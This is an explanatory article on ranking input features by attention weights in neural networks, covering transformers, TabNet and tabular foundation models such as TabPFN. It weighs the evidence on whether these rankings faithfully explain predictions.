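# Attention Weights as Feature Importance: How They Are Used to Rank Features and Whether They Explain Predictions

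## Attention weights, feature rankings and faithfulness

An attention layer in a neural network combines several inputs into one output and gives each input a share in the result, called its attention weight. The weights are never negative and add up to one, and a program can print them after every prediction, so it is easy to sort the inputs by weight and read the order as a ranking of importance. Researchers do this with all kinds of features (input variables), such as table columns, words and genes. Since 2019, researchers have disputed whether the ranking shows what the prediction depended on.

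Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models as versatile predictive engines for notifiable infectious diseases*, used attention weights to judge which inputs a disease forecaster relied on. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen-2.5-3B to predict monthly counts of cases or deaths in China and the United States. They turned each row of the surveillance table into a short Chinese sentence like "the number of plague cases in January 2009", which contains a date, a disease and an outcome (cases or deaths). They then added up the last layer's attention weights on the words for each of these. The date received a median of 40.3% to 47.9% of the attention, depending on the category of disease, which Wu and colleagues interpreted as "strong reliance on temporal context".

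That may well be true, but the other numbers cast doubt on the method. Wu and colleagues trained a separate model for each forecasting task, so the words for the disease and the outcome appear to be the same in every row that a given model reads, and they cannot explain why the forecast for March differs from the forecast for April. Yet the outcome words received a median of 33.1% to 35.9% of the attention, and the disease words another 14.5% to 24.2%. The date received less than half, though it is almost the only input that can change the forecast from month to month. The year and month also reached the prediction through two extra components whose output joins the calculation after the last attention layer, so the attention weights do not include that contribution. When the researchers removed these components, the forecaster's standing against rival methods stayed much the same.

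### How an attention layer computes its weights

The standard form of the calculation comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The model first turns each input into a vector, a list of numbers. *LATTLE* (2025) describes the next step for the columns of a table, in which the layer multiplies the vector of column *j* by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector. The layer compares the query of the position collecting information with the key of every available position. The value vector holds the content that gets passed on.

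The comparison is a dot product: multiply the query and the key number by number and add up the results. The layer divides this by the square root of *d*, the length of the key. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push the next step into a region where training barely moves. That next step, the softmax, raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

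$$\alpha_{pj} = \frac{\exp(q_p \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m} \exp(q_p \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $\alpha_{pj}$ is the attention weight that position *p* gives to input *j*. Take a table with three columns and keys of length four, so that the divisor is two:

| Column | Query · key | Score | Exponential of score | Attention weight | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (1, 0) |
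| Height | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 2) |
| Blood pressure | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (3, 1) |

The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight, which comes to about (0.94, 0.58). Two properties of the softmax matter when ranking columns. First, it never returns exactly zero, so even a useless column gets some weight. Second, the weights always sum to 1, so a column's weight also depends on the other columns' scores. If the score for height rose from 1 to 2, the weight on age would fall from 0.665 to 0.468, although nothing about age had changed.

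In self-attention, each input serves as the query in turn, and the layer computes the weights from the same inputs that it combines. This produces a square table of weights that is not symmetric, so the weight on height when age is the query can be much larger than the weight on age when height is the query. A transformer also runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices, and stacks the layers. The encoder of the original transformer (the part that turns the input text into internal vectors) had eight heads in each of six layers, so any word had 48 separate attention weights on any other. From the second layer on, the vector at the "age" position already contains information from the other columns. More generally, Chaszczewicz (2023) notes in a footnote to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that the inputs to an attention layer are not necessarily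 the inputs to the model.

Analysts usually get one number per feature by looking at the attention weights of a single query. Many models for tables add a summary token, often written CLS, for this query. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) describes it as a token that corresponds to no observed column and collects information from the others through attention. Only its final vector goes on to the part of the network that makes the prediction, so the weights it gives to the columns seem a natural measure of importance. In the disease forecaster, the last token of the sentence played this role. *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data* (2021) averages these weights over heads, layers and examples, and sorting the averages gives an attention ranking. *Learning to Explain* (2026) argues that averaging can discard information, as can ignoring the weights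 in the other direction, from the inputs to the summary token.

### Three questions that one ranking cannot settle

An attention ranking is one kind of feature attribution. In the most common form of attribution for text, each input token gets a score that estimates how important it was to the model's prediction (Sun, 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, doctoral thesis, Copenhagen). People who read these scores often want to know more, perhaps which features the model used, which carry information about the target in the data, or which cause the target in the world.

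A model for drug doses shows how much the answers can differ. *Development of a real-world, therapeutic drug monitoring–informed model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 595 dosing records from 257 children in intensive care to predict the daily dose of the antibiotic teicoplanin that clinicians had chosen. The best model was TabNet, a neural network for tables that assigns attention weights to the columns in several steps and combines them into one importance score per column. Body weight scored highest (0.219), followed by whether the child was also receiving the antibiotic imipenem (0.204) and height (0.180). CK-MB, a blood marker of heart damage, scored lowest (0.002).

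If the scores accurately reflect what the model used, it hardly used CK-MB. In the data, however, CK-MB has a clear statistical association with the dose (p < 0.001), as do the nine other predictors. Both can be true because a model that already has body weight, age and height may gain little from another column that carries some of the same information. But a doctor who read the ranking as a list of what is associated with the dose would wrongly conclude that CK-MB is not.

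The dispute over attention is mostly about which features a model used. Even a perfect account of that would leave open whether those features cause the outcome, because the model learned from associations in records. In Wang and colleagues' study, the concentration of teicoplanin in the blood ranked fourth, and higher concentrations went with higher doses. They attribute this to clinicians adjusting doses in response to blood tests, not to a causal pharmacokinetic relationship. The dose may instead affect the concentration, since a child on a higher dose will tend to have more of the drug in the blood. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTFT*, describe a forecaster for intensive care in which one feature accounts for 44% of the displayed contribution to blood pressure. They designed their explanation analyses to test stability, not to establish causal or physiological mechanisms.

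### Faithfulness, plausibility and causal influence

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, how far it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction, from its plausibility, how far it convinces people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who consults a prediction of reoffending.

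They therefore hold that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This rules out a popular kind of evidence, agreement between attention weights and expert judgement. For example, *Demographic-aware temporal graph attention for fair and accurate cardiac abnormality detection* compares a model's attention weights on the leads of an electrocardiogram with expert rankings of those leads, and reports rank correlations of 0.71 for younger women and 0.68 for elderly women. The paper calls this clinical coherence and not formal validation, which seems right, because the correlations would be just as high if the attention matched the experts' rankings while the predictions depended on something else.

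Tests of faithfulness need to measure causal influence on the model's output, meaning how much the prediction changes when someone changes one feature, or one component inside the model, and keeps the rest fixed. This influence does not show what causes a real-world outcome such as a disease or a dose. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports such a test on TabPFNv2, a model that predicts a new row of a table by using labelled rows. In layer 9, attention concentrates on a handful of those rows. Replacing that pattern with equal weights for all rows cut accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49, no better than always guessing the most common class, so the predictions clearly depend on the pattern. But because these weights apply to rows, the experiment does not test whether attention ranks columns correctly.

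The usual interventions on features are forms of ablation, which means removing or disabling something to see what changes. One can delete the top-ranked features and check whether the prediction changes (comprehensiveness), or keep only those features and check whether it stays the same (sufficiency). Sun cautions that such edits can produce inputs unlike any in the training data, so a large change in the prediction may be partly due to the unusual input.

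Any ranking also relies on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. They do not endorse this assumption, and it can fail. A fact-checking model, for example, may need to match the name "Rodney" in a claim with the same name in the evidence, and a list of separate scores cannot express that match. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic will always find inputs on which a given method fails. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs than whether it is faithful at all. This is a sensible way to judge attention too, and fairer than searching for single counterexamples.

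### Other measures of importance

Much of the evidence on attention comes from comparing attention weights with other attributions. The simplest is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes very slightly. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compute the gradient with the attention weights held fixed, so it leaves out any effect an input has on the output by changing those weights.

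Integrated gradients add up the gradients along a path from a neutral baseline, such as an all-black image, to the actual input. The method can therefore credit a feature that changed the output partway along the path, even if the output no longer responds to that feature at the actual input.

Leave-one-out, a cruder method, removes one input, reruns the model and measures how much the output changes. For a classifier, Jain and Wallace calculate this change as half the sum of the absolute differences in the class probabilities.

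*OPTIMUS* (2025) defines permutation importance as the drop in a model's performance after shuffling one feature's values across examples. *TabPFN-based explainable machine learning for predicting neonatal hyperbilirubinemia* studied jaundice in newborns. Shuffling the number of diseases the mother had lowered the AUROC (a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) from 0.9991 to 0.8725, the largest drop for any feature.

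SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory to score each feature by its average marginal contribution to the prediction over all possible subsets of features. In practice, software has to approximate this average. Because SHAP scores have a sign, Wang and colleagues could see that imipenem, second in importance, had no consistent direction of effect across the children, which their TabNet ranking could not show.

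Permutation importance measures a feature's effect on accuracy over a whole dataset, while the other measures, in their basic form, concern a single output. Xu and colleagues removed heart rate, oxygen saturation and temperature from the inputs of a model that forecasts breathing rate. This altered about 45% of the clinical input slots, but the average error went from 3.08 to 3.04 breaths per minute, a difference well within the noise. Individual forecasts may still have shifted, which a measure based on predictions would detect but one based on accuracy would miss. Disagreement between attention and any one of these measures is therefore not necessarily evidence against attention.

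### From language processing to tables, images and genes

Attention entered language processing in the mid-2010s through machine translation, where it let a network draw on any word of the source sentence. Researchers soon began using it to interpret models as well. Jain and Wallace quote a 2016 paper by Li and colleagues for the common view that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". They list half a dozen other works from 2015 to 2018 that make similar claims, and admit that one of the two authors had made such a claim himself. Vaswani and colleagues were more guarded, writing that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models" as a side benefit. As far as Jain and Wallace knew, nobody had formally tested the assumption that highly weighted words were responsible for the output. Their tests on text classifiers, and the replies to them, began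 the dispute.

Doubt about whether attention weights explain predictions has since spread to other fields, though unevenly. *TabOmics* (2026) presents a model for very wide tables of molecular data that scores each gene by attention. The paper cites the 2019 papers as a reason to doubt such scores, so it tests them on synthetic tables where the informative features are known. Other papers accept the weights without this kind of check. *Deep learning to predict emergency department revisit using static and dynamic features* uses gradients to rank the measurements that change over time, but it ranks the static features by their average attention scores.

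In cancer genomics, *Enhancing cancer classification accuracy with a self-attention network* ranks 44,607 features by mean attention weight in each of 1,000 trained models, keeps the top 1,000 from each, and counts how often each feature recurs. A feature that recurs often receives high attention weights consistently across models, but the classifications may not depend on it.

Image models divide a picture into patches, and *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) uses the summary token's attention to these patches as a proxy for explainability. The same paper tracks "rogue" patches, whose internal vectors grow abnormally large and which then receive extra attention from the summary token. A heat-map made from those attention weights would highlight rogue patches whether or not they show anything relevant to the label.

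Some clinical researchers now include this warning in their own papers. In *Multimodal spatiotemporal graph convolutional attention network for dynamic risk stratification*, reviewers found that a rehabilitation nursing model's attention maps often highlighted clinically sensible features but sometimes emphasized unexpected ones for no clear clinical reason. The paper advises readers to treat the maps as "model focus rather than definitive causal importance".

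## Ranking input features with an attention layer

The most direct way to rank the columns of a table by attention is to put the attention layer on the raw inputs, before other layers mix them. Škrlj, Džeroski and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Importance Estimation with Self-Attention Networks*, built a network of this kind. Its first layer computes one score per column, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and multiplies each column's value by its own weight:

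$$\Omega(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{h=1}^{k} x \odot \mathrm{softmax}(W^{h}x + b^{h})$$

Here $x$ is one row of the table, and $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication. Each of the $k$ heads has a vector of constants $b^h$ and a matrix $W^h$ with one row and one column per feature. The entry of $W^h$ in row *j* and column *m* sets how strongly the value of feature *m* affects the score of feature *j*. The layer has no queries or keys. Two dense layers then turn the weighted row into a prediction.

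The attention layer outputs one weight for each input column, in the same order. Škrlj and colleagues contrast tables with text, where each sentence contains different words. A table column holds the same variable in every row, so averaging its weight over many rows makes sense.

### Three scores from the same layer

The network gives a fresh set of weights for every row, and a ranking needs one number per column. Škrlj and colleagues propose three ways to get it. With $a(x)$ for the softmax weights averaged over heads and $n$ for the number of rows, they are:

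$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a(x_i) \qquad R^{c} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a(x_i)\,[\hat{y}_i = y_i] \qquad R^{G} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{h=1}^{k} \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{diag}(W^{h}))$$

The first, $R$, is the plain average over all rows. It discards the differences between rows, so a column that gets a weight of 0.5 in a tenth of the rows and almost nothing elsewhere gets about the same score as a column that gets 0.05 in every row.

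The bracket in the second formula equals one when the prediction is correct and zero when it is wrong, so $R^c$ uses only the rows that the network classified correctly. Škrlj and colleagues expect these rows to give less noisy weights, especially when there are few examples and the classifier is mediocre. The order of the columns can change, as in this invented example:

| | Age | Height | Blood pressure |
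|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (correct) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Row 2 (correct) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Row 3 (wrong) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| $R$, all rows | 0.433 | 0.200 | 0.367 |
| $R^c$, correct rows only | 0.400 | 0.167 | 0.100 |

Blood pressure drops from second place to last. $R^c$ does not show what misled the model in row 3. Its scores add up to 0.667, the network's accuracy, rather than 1, because the formula still divides by all three rows. This division does not affect the features' order.

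The third score, $R^G$, does not use the data once training is over. It applies a softmax to the diagonal of the weight matrix, where each entry links a feature to its own score. Škrlj and colleagues posit that these "self-relations" correspond to importance. The score leaves out the constants $b^h$, although a large constant can give a column a high weight in every row. It also leaves out the off-diagonal entries, through which one feature raises or lowers another's weight. The softmax gives the smallest share to the most negative number, so a column whose value strongly reduces its own weight ranks last, below columns with no self-relation.

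An appendix to the same paper describes a variant that applies the softmax along each row of the matrix and then takes the diagonal. This compares a feature's self-relation with its relations to other features. Suppose the matrix has the rows (2, 3) and (0, 1). The main version gives the two features 0.731 and 0.269, while the variant gives them 0.269 and 0.731. The same trained network would then produce opposite rankings, with no way to tell from its predictions which one to prefer. Škrlj and colleagues did not use the variant in their experiments.

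### Gates that do not share out a fixed total

A layer that multiplies each column by one number is often called a gate. Softmax makes the weights sum to 1, so raising one column's weight lowers others. With 20,000 columns, the average weight is 0.00005, and later layers have to scale the values back up. Other gates avoid this by scoring columns without a fixed total. Researchers often call these scores attention, though they are not attention weights in the strict sense.

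Organisciak, Shum and colleagues (2022), in *RobIn*, used a squeeze-and-excitation gate, a design from image recognition, to diagnose schizophrenia. Their data came from 151 patients of a hospital in Lagos, with 31 attributes such as speech, mood and concentration. The "squeeze" replaces each attribute with its average over the patients in a batch. The "excitation" passes the vector of averages, $c$, through two small layers:

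$$s = \sigma(W_2\,\delta(W_1 c))$$

The function $\delta$ sets negative numbers to zero, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ maps each result separately into the range from 0 to 1, so all attributes can score high at once. In the example Organisciak and colleagues show, speech scores high and no attribute scores particularly low.

The researchers report that these scores are identical for all test cases and consider this a source of robustness. But identical scores cannot explain why one patient received the diagnosis and another did not. The averages are also hard to interpret because the researchers converted each distinct text answer to a number, so an average depends partly on which number each answer happened to get.

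Amekoe, Dilmi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Reinforcement Attention Mechanism For Tabular Learning*, kept queries and keys but dropped the softmax. Two networks each read the whole row. One produces a query $q_j$ for every column and the other a key $k_j$, both made of $d_k$ numbers between 0 and 1. The gate is their scaled dot product:

$$a_j = \frac{q_j \cdot k_j}{d_k}$$

In the simplest version, a linear model then takes a weighted sum of the gated columns, so column *j* contributes exactly $\beta_j a_j x_j$ to the output (for a classifier, to the log-odds). This contribution is a better basis for a ranking than the gate alone because it has a sign and includes the column's value, and because the contributions add up to the whole output apart from any constant.

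Even so, it can miss a column that matters. Amekoe and colleagues give the example of an outcome that equals $5x_1 - 5x_2$ when $x_5$ is zero or less and $5x_3 - 5x_4$ when $x_5$ is positive. A perfect model can use $x_5$ to open and close the gates of the other four columns without adding $x_5$ itself to the sum. $x_5$ then gets a score of zero even though the outcome depends heavily on it, so they advise against using the scores directly to select features for a whole dataset.

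### TabNet's sequence of masks

TabNet, the model behind the ranking of predictors for teicoplanin doses, applies a gate several times in a row. Arık and Pfister (2021), in *TabNet*, call each gate a mask and each round a decision step. At step *i*, the model computes a mask with one weight per column, multiplies the columns by it, and processes the result. Part of the output goes towards the prediction, and the rest, $z_i$, helps to compute the next mask:

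$$M_i = \mathrm{sparsemax}(P_{i-1} \odot h_i(z_{i-1})) \qquad P_i = \prod_{m=1}^{i} (\gamma - M_m)$$

The function $h_i$ is a small trainable layer. Sparsemax, like the softmax, returns non-negative weights that add up to one, but it can return exact zeros. It turns the scores 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example into 1, 0 and 0, where the softmax gave 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A column with zero weight at a step contributes nothing directly to that step's output.

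The factor $P$ records how much the earlier steps have used each column. Arık and Pfister choose the constant $\gamma$ before training. At $\gamma = 1$ the model can use a column at only one step, and larger values let it reuse columns more freely. A low $\gamma$ pushes the model to spread its weights over more columns, so the ranking depends on both $\gamma$ and the data.

To get one score per column, TabNet has to combine the masks from all the steps. It weights each step by the size of its contribution to the prediction. If $d_{i,c}$ are the numbers that step *i* passes on to the final layer, then for a single row:

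$$\eta_i = \sum_{c} \max(0, d_{i,c}) \qquad \mathrm{score}_j = \frac{\sum_i \eta_i M_{i,j}}{\sum_{m} \sum_i \eta_i M_{i,m}}$$

Suppose the first step puts all its weight on age and has $\eta = 1$, while the second splits its weight equally between height and blood pressure and has $\eta = 3$. The weighted sums are 1, 1.5 and 1.5, and dividing by their total gives scores of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. Averaging such scores over rows gives a ranking for the whole dataset.

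Arık and Pfister write that a mask weight would correspond to the column's importance if the processing inside a step were linear, but it is not, so the weight is only an approximation. The sum also gives a step's columns no credit for that step when all its $d_{i,c}$ are negative, because $\eta_i$ is then zero. The step still passes on $z_i$, which can determine which columns the next step selects. A column used at such a step would be in the same position as $x_5$ above.

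TabNet turns each category in a categorical column into a single trainable number, so that one weight covers the whole column. Arık and Pfister note that longer embeddings may sometimes improve performance slightly but could make the individual dimensions hard to interpret.

In *Stable and Interpretable Deep Learning for Tabular Data*, Wa, Lu and Wang (2023) kept TabNet's structure but replaced sparsemax with entmax, which can also return zeros, to better balance sparsity and expressive power. They also added a measure of how stable the model's explanations are.

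### One token per column

Gates multiply the raw values, whereas a transformer first turns each column into a vector, or token, and lets the tokens exchange information. The FT-Transformer, introduced in *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data*, does this with a component called the feature tokenizer. For a numerical column with value $x_j$, the token is:

$$T_j = b_j + x_j W_j$$

Each column *j* has its own learned vectors, $b_j$ and $W_j$. A categorical column uses a learned vector for each category instead of $x_j W_j$. The model then adds a summary token and passes all the tokens through $L$ transformer layers.

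Let $p_{ihl}$ be the summary token's attention weights on the other tokens for row *i*, in head *h* of layer *l*. With $H$ heads per layer and $n$ rows, the attention ranking sorts the columns by:

$$p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{H L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{l=1}^{L} p_{ihl}$$

The paper calls this technique a heuristic. It weights all heads and layers equally, whereas TabNet's steps can have different weights. The summary token also directs some of its attention to itself, and a ranking of columns has to exclude that share.

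The formula also uses only a small part of what the transformer computes. With 50 columns, a gate produces 50 numbers per row of data, while each self-attention head in every layer produces a 50-by-50 matrix, or 2,500 numbers, plus those for the summary token. Organisciak and colleagues, who used both in the same network, give an example of what the matrix can express but a gate cannot, which is an attribute that matters only when another attribute has a particular value or is missing. The gate gives the first attribute a single score for all patients, while the matrix can show more attention between the two attributes in the relevant patients.

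Analysts can turn an attention matrix into a ranking in several ways. The FT-Transformer uses the summary token's row of weights. AutoInt, an older model that also turns columns into tokens, has no such row because it makes its predictions without a summary token. An analyst could instead add up the attention each column receives from all the others, or use only the diagonal, as Škrlj and colleagues do with their weight matrix. A column that receives attention from many other columns but little from the summary token would rank high by summed attention and low by the FT-Transformer's method.

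### Attention across columns in foundation models

The models described so far learn from one table at a time. A tabular foundation model trains once on many tables, usually synthetic, and then uses the labelled rows of an unfamiliar table to predict the labels of new rows, with no further training. TabPFN is the best-known family. Its first version turned each row, with its label, into a single token, as *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) explains, so it had no attention across columns to inspect.

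TabPFNv2 gives every cell of the table its own vector and alternates between attention across columns (among the cells of a row) and attention across rows (among the cells of a column). *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes each row as having one token for each of the *d* features plus one for the label. When a row's label is unknown, the model inserts a dummy label, and the final vector at that position gives the prediction. The label token therefore serves as a summary token, and its attention to the feature tokens is the natural choice for ranking features.

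Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues (2025) rank features using attention weights in *TabPFN-Wide*. They trained TabPFNv2 further so that it could handle tables with more than 30,000 features, such as those in cancer genomics. A feature's score is its entry in the last row of the attention matrix, averaged over all data rows, heads and layers. They describe this as attention "towards the label", but by their formula the last row holds the attention from the label token to the features.

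Kolberg and colleagues leave out attention across rows. This is reasonable for ranking columns, but that attention matters to the model. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* reports that accuracy collapsed after flattening it in a single layer of TabPFNv2.

*TabOmics* uses the same score but averages it only over the test rows, whose labels the model is predicting. In a labelled row, the label token already contains the answer, so its attention may serve another purpose, perhaps helping the model learn how the features relate to the known label. Averaging over all rows mixes the two kinds of attention, and the labelled rows dominate the average when they far outnumber the test rows.

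### When a token is not a column

Kolberg and colleagues could not read these scores from TabPFNv2 with its default settings, because the model groups features, adds new ones computed from the data, and may remove some of the originals. They turned off all three steps, both in training and in the attention analysis, so that each token matched one column of the table.

Grouping several features into one token saves computation. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report from the models' developer, Prior Labs, TabPFN-2.5 has a third as many column tokens as features. If a token combines age, height and blood pressure, an attention weight of 0.6 on it could be due to any one of them or to a combination, and the weight alone is not enough to tell which.

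TabPFN-3 groups features into overlapping triplets. Each triplet contains one feature and two others a fixed number of places further along, wrapping around at the end of the table. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) describes this kind of grouping with shifts of 0, 1 and 3, so the first token holds columns 1, 2 and 4, the second holds columns 2, 3 and 5, and so on. Column 4 appears in the tokens that start at columns 1, 3 and 4. An analyst could adopt the convention of crediting each weight to the column that starts the triplet, but the weight doesn't measure that column alone. The triplets also depend on the order of the columns, which is arbitrary in most tables.

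The next stage of TabPFN-3 compresses each row into four summary tokens and joins them into one vector. The final stage, which makes the prediction, uses only these row vectors. The four tokens do attend to the triplets, but many layers of attention across rows come afterward.

Prior Labs' software complicates the ranking further by averaging predictions over several runs, each on a differently transformed copy of the table. Some copies include extra columns from a singular value decomposition, each a weighted mixture of the original columns. When a table is too wide, each run uses only some of the features. If the table also has more than 100,000 rows, a small tree model selects those features by its own measure of importance, so the attention layer ranks only columns that the tree model has already ranked highly.

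Codes that identify the columns cause a different problem. The FT-Transformer learns separate vectors for each column, so it can distinguish age from height. A foundation model receives new columns with every table and has to encode all their values with the same layer. *TabOmics* explains that cells with the same standardized value would otherwise get identical tokens, whichever column they came from. To distinguish them, its model adds the same random vector to every cell in a column. This vector depends only on the column's position in the table, not on what the column means.

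The model computes keys from tokens that include the random vector, so the vector can raise or lower a column's attention weight for reasons unrelated to the data. Swapping two columns can change the weights on both. To reduce this effect, *TabOmics* runs the model on several copies of the table with the columns in different random orders, assigns the scores back to the original columns, and averages them.

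*TabFM* (2026) uses rotary codes in its attention across columns. These rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the score between two columns depends partly on how far apart they are in the table. That distance is rarely meaningful, unlike the distance between words in a sentence. *nanoTabPFN* (2025), a small teaching version of TabPFNv2, has no positional codes, so reordering the columns has no effect. However, the model also cannot distinguish two columns with the same values, a limitation that *TabOmics* describes.

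### Which heads and layers to average

The rankings from the FT-Transformer and TabPFN-Wide give every head and every layer the same weight. Kolberg and colleagues acknowledge that attention varies substantially between heads and between layers, but argue that the features that stand out across many rows, heads and layers are probably the important ones. Their argument would be more convincing if the heads mattered about equally to the prediction.

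JadAllah, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data*, found that they do not. They studied TransTab, a transformer for tables, with eight heads in each of six layers, on 40 datasets. Their importance score for a head multiplies the head's output $A_h(x)$ by the gradient of the model's error $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to that output, and averages the absolute value over the training data:

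$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|A_h(x)^{\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial A_h(x)}\right|$$

The product estimates how much the error would change if the head's output shrank to zero. To check the score, they removed 10, 20, 30 and 40 of the 48 heads in different orders. Removing the lowest-scoring heads first preserved performance best in 116 of 160 comparisons (40 datasets at four levels of removal). Random removal did best in 33, and removing the highest-scoring heads first did best in 11.

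The important heads were scattered across the layers, and their positions changed from one dataset to the next. On PC3, a dataset of software metrics, one layer contained mostly unimportant heads but also the most important of all 48. No fixed rule, such as "use the last layer", would pick out the right heads on every dataset.

Averaging the heads equally can therefore mislead. For example, a model might have four heads, of which only the first affects the prediction. The first head gives 0.9 of its attention to age and 0.1 to height, while each of the other three gives 0.2 to age and 0.8 to height. The average is 0.375 for age and 0.625 for height, so height ranks first even though the only head that affects the prediction favors age. Weighting each head by its importance score would put age first. JadAllah and colleagues did not try this, since they wanted to understand and prune heads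 rather than rank columns. They also note that they tested only one architecture.

The ranking also depends on which layer the weights come from. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) includes heat-maps of TabPFN's attention, which concentrates on the label in layer 3, spreads over the features in the middle layers, and concentrates on the two informative features in layer 12. Averaging over all layers obscures these differences. The last layer shows the informative features most clearly here, but by then an "age" token also carries information from other tokens.

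Organisciak and colleagues ran into the same trade-off. They write that early self-attention layers tend to spread their weights evenly, while later ones pick out particular features after several rounds of abstraction. They therefore applied a single self-attention layer to the input data and fed its output into every later stage of the network, including the last. The weights then refer to the original attributes, and training adjusts them directly through the final classification.

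The order of operations inside a layer also affects attention weights. TabPFN-style models usually run attention across columns first and then across rows. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reversed this order in *LimiX-2M*, with a processing layer in between. They argue that in the usual order, the first layer has to compare columns by their raw values, without information about how each column is distributed. On a small synthetic table, the target's attention went mostly to itself in the usual order but spread to other columns in the reversed order, especially to the target's direct causes. An analyst comparing two such models might attribute the difference to the data when it came from the order of the attention steps.

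### Why users choose attention

The main attraction of ranking features by attention is speed. The FT-Transformer scores a row's features in one forward pass, the same run through the network that produces the prediction. The permutation test in the same paper takes one more pass than the number of features, so a table with 20,000 genes would take 20,001 passes. Integrated gradients can be orders of magnitude slower than attention, according to the paper. The $R^G$ score of Škrlj and colleagues is even faster to compute than the FT-Transformer's scores, because reading a diagonal takes the same time however many rows the table has.

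Kolberg and colleagues add a reason that applies to wide tables. SHAP has to compute scores for every feature many times, and small samples make the results unstable. Researchers often respond by removing some features first, which risks discarding the ones they are looking for. Attention scores cover all the features at once. Kolberg and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace's doubts but still consider the scores worth examining, with care.

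Users also like that attention comes from inside the model. Škrlj and colleagues object that SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple model around one prediction) treat the network as a black box and approximate its outputs without using its structure. Amekoe and colleagues warn that such tools can introduce their own biases. Reading the weights avoids this approximation, but ranking features by weight still assumes that a larger weight means a larger influence.

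Storing attention weights can take a lot of memory. The number of entries in the matrix in Škrlj and colleagues' layer is the square of the number of features, so 60,000 features produce 3.6 billion entries. Modern attention software saves memory by never storing the full set of weights, so a program cannot retrieve them afterwards. On the widest table in the *TabOmics* tests, with 57,133 features, storing the weights for a single row in one layer would have taken about 39 gigabytes. The model therefore computes the label token's weights separately when a user asks for importance scores.

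### Earlier methods of feature selection

Researchers compared features in pairs to rank them before transformers existed. Roffo (2025), in *The Origin of Self-Attention*, traces this line of work, in which his own method, Infinite Feature Selection, has the leading part. The method dates from 2015, the same year as the paper that brought attention to machine translation. It starts with a matrix $A$ whose entries say how strongly each pair of features is related, for example through their correlation and variance. It then adds up the connections between features along paths of every length:

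$$S = \sum_{l=1}^{\infty} \alpha^{l} A^{l} = (I - \alpha A)^{-1} - I$$

The constant $\alpha$ is small enough for the sum to converge, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The square of $A$ covers features linked through one intermediate feature, the cube covers those linked through two, and so on. The method ranks features by their row totals in $S$.

Roffo argues that self-attention is a special case of this scheme, with a learned matrix and paths of length one. Both methods compare every feature with every other, but Infinite Feature Selection is designed to rank features and produces one fixed ranking for a whole dataset. A transformer computes new weights for every row to mix value vectors, and it is trained to make good predictions, whether or not the weights rank the features well. Roffo does not claim that his method introduced self-attention in its modern form.

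Roffo's timeline includes a 2014 "attentional neural network" that reweighted features to recognise noisy images, and two later methods, AFS and Sequential Attention, that explicitly use attention weights to choose features.

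## Ranking latent embeddings with an attention layer

The layer built by Škrlj and colleagues acts directly on the table, so it has one weight per column. Many models instead put an encoder between the inputs and the attention layer. The encoder turns the inputs into a latent embedding, a vector of learned numbers, and the attention layer weighs parts of that embedding. An analyst can still sort the weights, but the ranking consists of items such as "latent 7", and finding out which inputs went into latent 7 takes further work.

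### What the weights rank

In the simplest arrangement, the encoder compresses all the inputs into one bottleneck embedding, a vector with fewer numbers than the input. A gate or a self-attention layer then gives a weight to each coordinate (each number in the vector), and these weights rank the coordinates.

Other models produce several latent vectors, such as one per time step, image patch or data source, and use attention to pool them into one. *Predicting Individual Differences in Lipreading From Eye-Tracking and Pupillometry* (2026) describes a model that tells strong lipreaders from weak ones by how they watch a silent video. Separate encoders process gaze movement over time, summary pupil and viewing statistics, and a map of where on the screen the person looked. The model then takes a weighted sum of the three vectors, with weights that add up to 1.

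The weights therefore rank data sources, but the sources' labels can be misleading because the pupil summary includes several measures of how far the gaze was from the talker's lips, and the gaze sequence includes pupil diameter. The movement of the talker's lips has no weight of its own, but it affects the gaze vector by scaling each video frame's contribution.

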